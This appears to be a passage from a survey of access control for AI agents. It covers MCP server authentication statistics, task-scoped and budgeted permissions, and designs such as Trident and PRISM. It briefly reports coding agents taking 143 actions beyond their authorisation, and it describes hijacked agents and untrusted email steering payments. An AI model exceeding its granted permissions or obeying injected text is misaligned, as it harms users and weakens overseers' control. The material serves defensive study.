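Practice is well behind the specifications. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used internet search tools to find 28,715 possible servers, then contacted each one and found 7,973 that were live and responded as an MCP server should.

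| How the server checks who is connecting | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Many of the open servers may be harmless. Most of those in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. But one server meant for internal use gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

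Using OAuth didn't guarantee a secure server either. The team tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The sample wasn't random, because the tests required servers that let new programs register automatically, and the team had to exclude 316 candidates with strict company access controls. The better-protected servers may therefore be missing. The result suggests that flaws are common in OAuth servers, but it doesn't show that every one has a flaw.

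*Exposed by Design* (2026) counted servers differently and found that 380 of 414 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The corresponding figure from Zhou and colleagues, which includes servers that used fixed keys, is 69.55%. The samples differ, but in both, most servers couldn't use OAuth's scopes to limit what an agent did for a user.

### Can anyone list a task's permissions in advance?

Phone-style permissions work poorly for agents because nobody can list everything a task will need in advance. Task-scoped permissions have the same problem, and users may also not think to mention limits that seem obvious to them.

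*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for the objection. The researchers recorded 143 actions by coding agents that exceeded their authorisation. In 132 cases, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor its tool results. When the researchers stated the rules and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents they tested proposed an action that broke them. Clear limits can evidently help a great deal, but somebody has to write them, and in Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who answered every prompt.

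Software also makes mistakes when it writes the list. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes earlier tests in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't. A task may also have no single correct list, because two sets of permissions might each be enough without either being a narrower version of the other. Choosing between them requires judging which kind of access matters more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope, a system that looks for the smallest set, makes this choice with a cost formula, and that its developers don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique.

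Permissions may be easier to fit to each task for agents than for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every job. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. *PRISM* (2026) tested a system that chooses a role from the task description alone. The system reduced the harm a hijacked agent could do to 15.9% of the level with full access, and predicted which permissions were necessary with 88.7% accuracy. Agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. That rate might be acceptable for research or drafting, but a company would want a higher one before relying on the system to pay suppliers.

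Another approach is to fix the form of a permission in advance and fill in the details later. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the supplier's name is in an email the agent hasn't read. Before the agent opens it, the system selects a rule that permits one payment to a known supplier, up to perhaps $2,500. The email can identify the supplier, but the account number has to come from the company's own records, so a stranger's email can't add a new account.

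This works well when trusted records exist, but it fails for a supplier the company has never paid before. *aiAuthZ* had the same problem. Its strict list of approved recipients blocked a legitimate first payment, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Someone would have to verify the new account and add it to the list.

Agents could also start with few permissions and request more as they learn what they need. Progent works this way, and Zhou and Zhang suggest approving a limited exploration first. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, add a budget. The agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within boundaries that the owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses up part of the budget, so the agent can compare how much of it different plans would use and return permissions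 it no longer needs.

The price rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of permissions. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to change things or send data out. If *φ* is the fraction of the combination that the session has already reached, the system multiplies the cost by

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*).

With one of the three, *φ* = 1/3 and the cost rises by half, and with two it triples. The third would make the cost infinite, so the system refuses. Anything the agent has read counts until the session ends, even if the agent loses access to the source, because the text is still in the model's working history.

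Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget. Their strict rule would also stop the agent from emailing Ana's expense summary to Alice, because the task involves outsiders' receipts, private figures and an outgoing email. The agent could write the summary, but Ana would have to send it herself.
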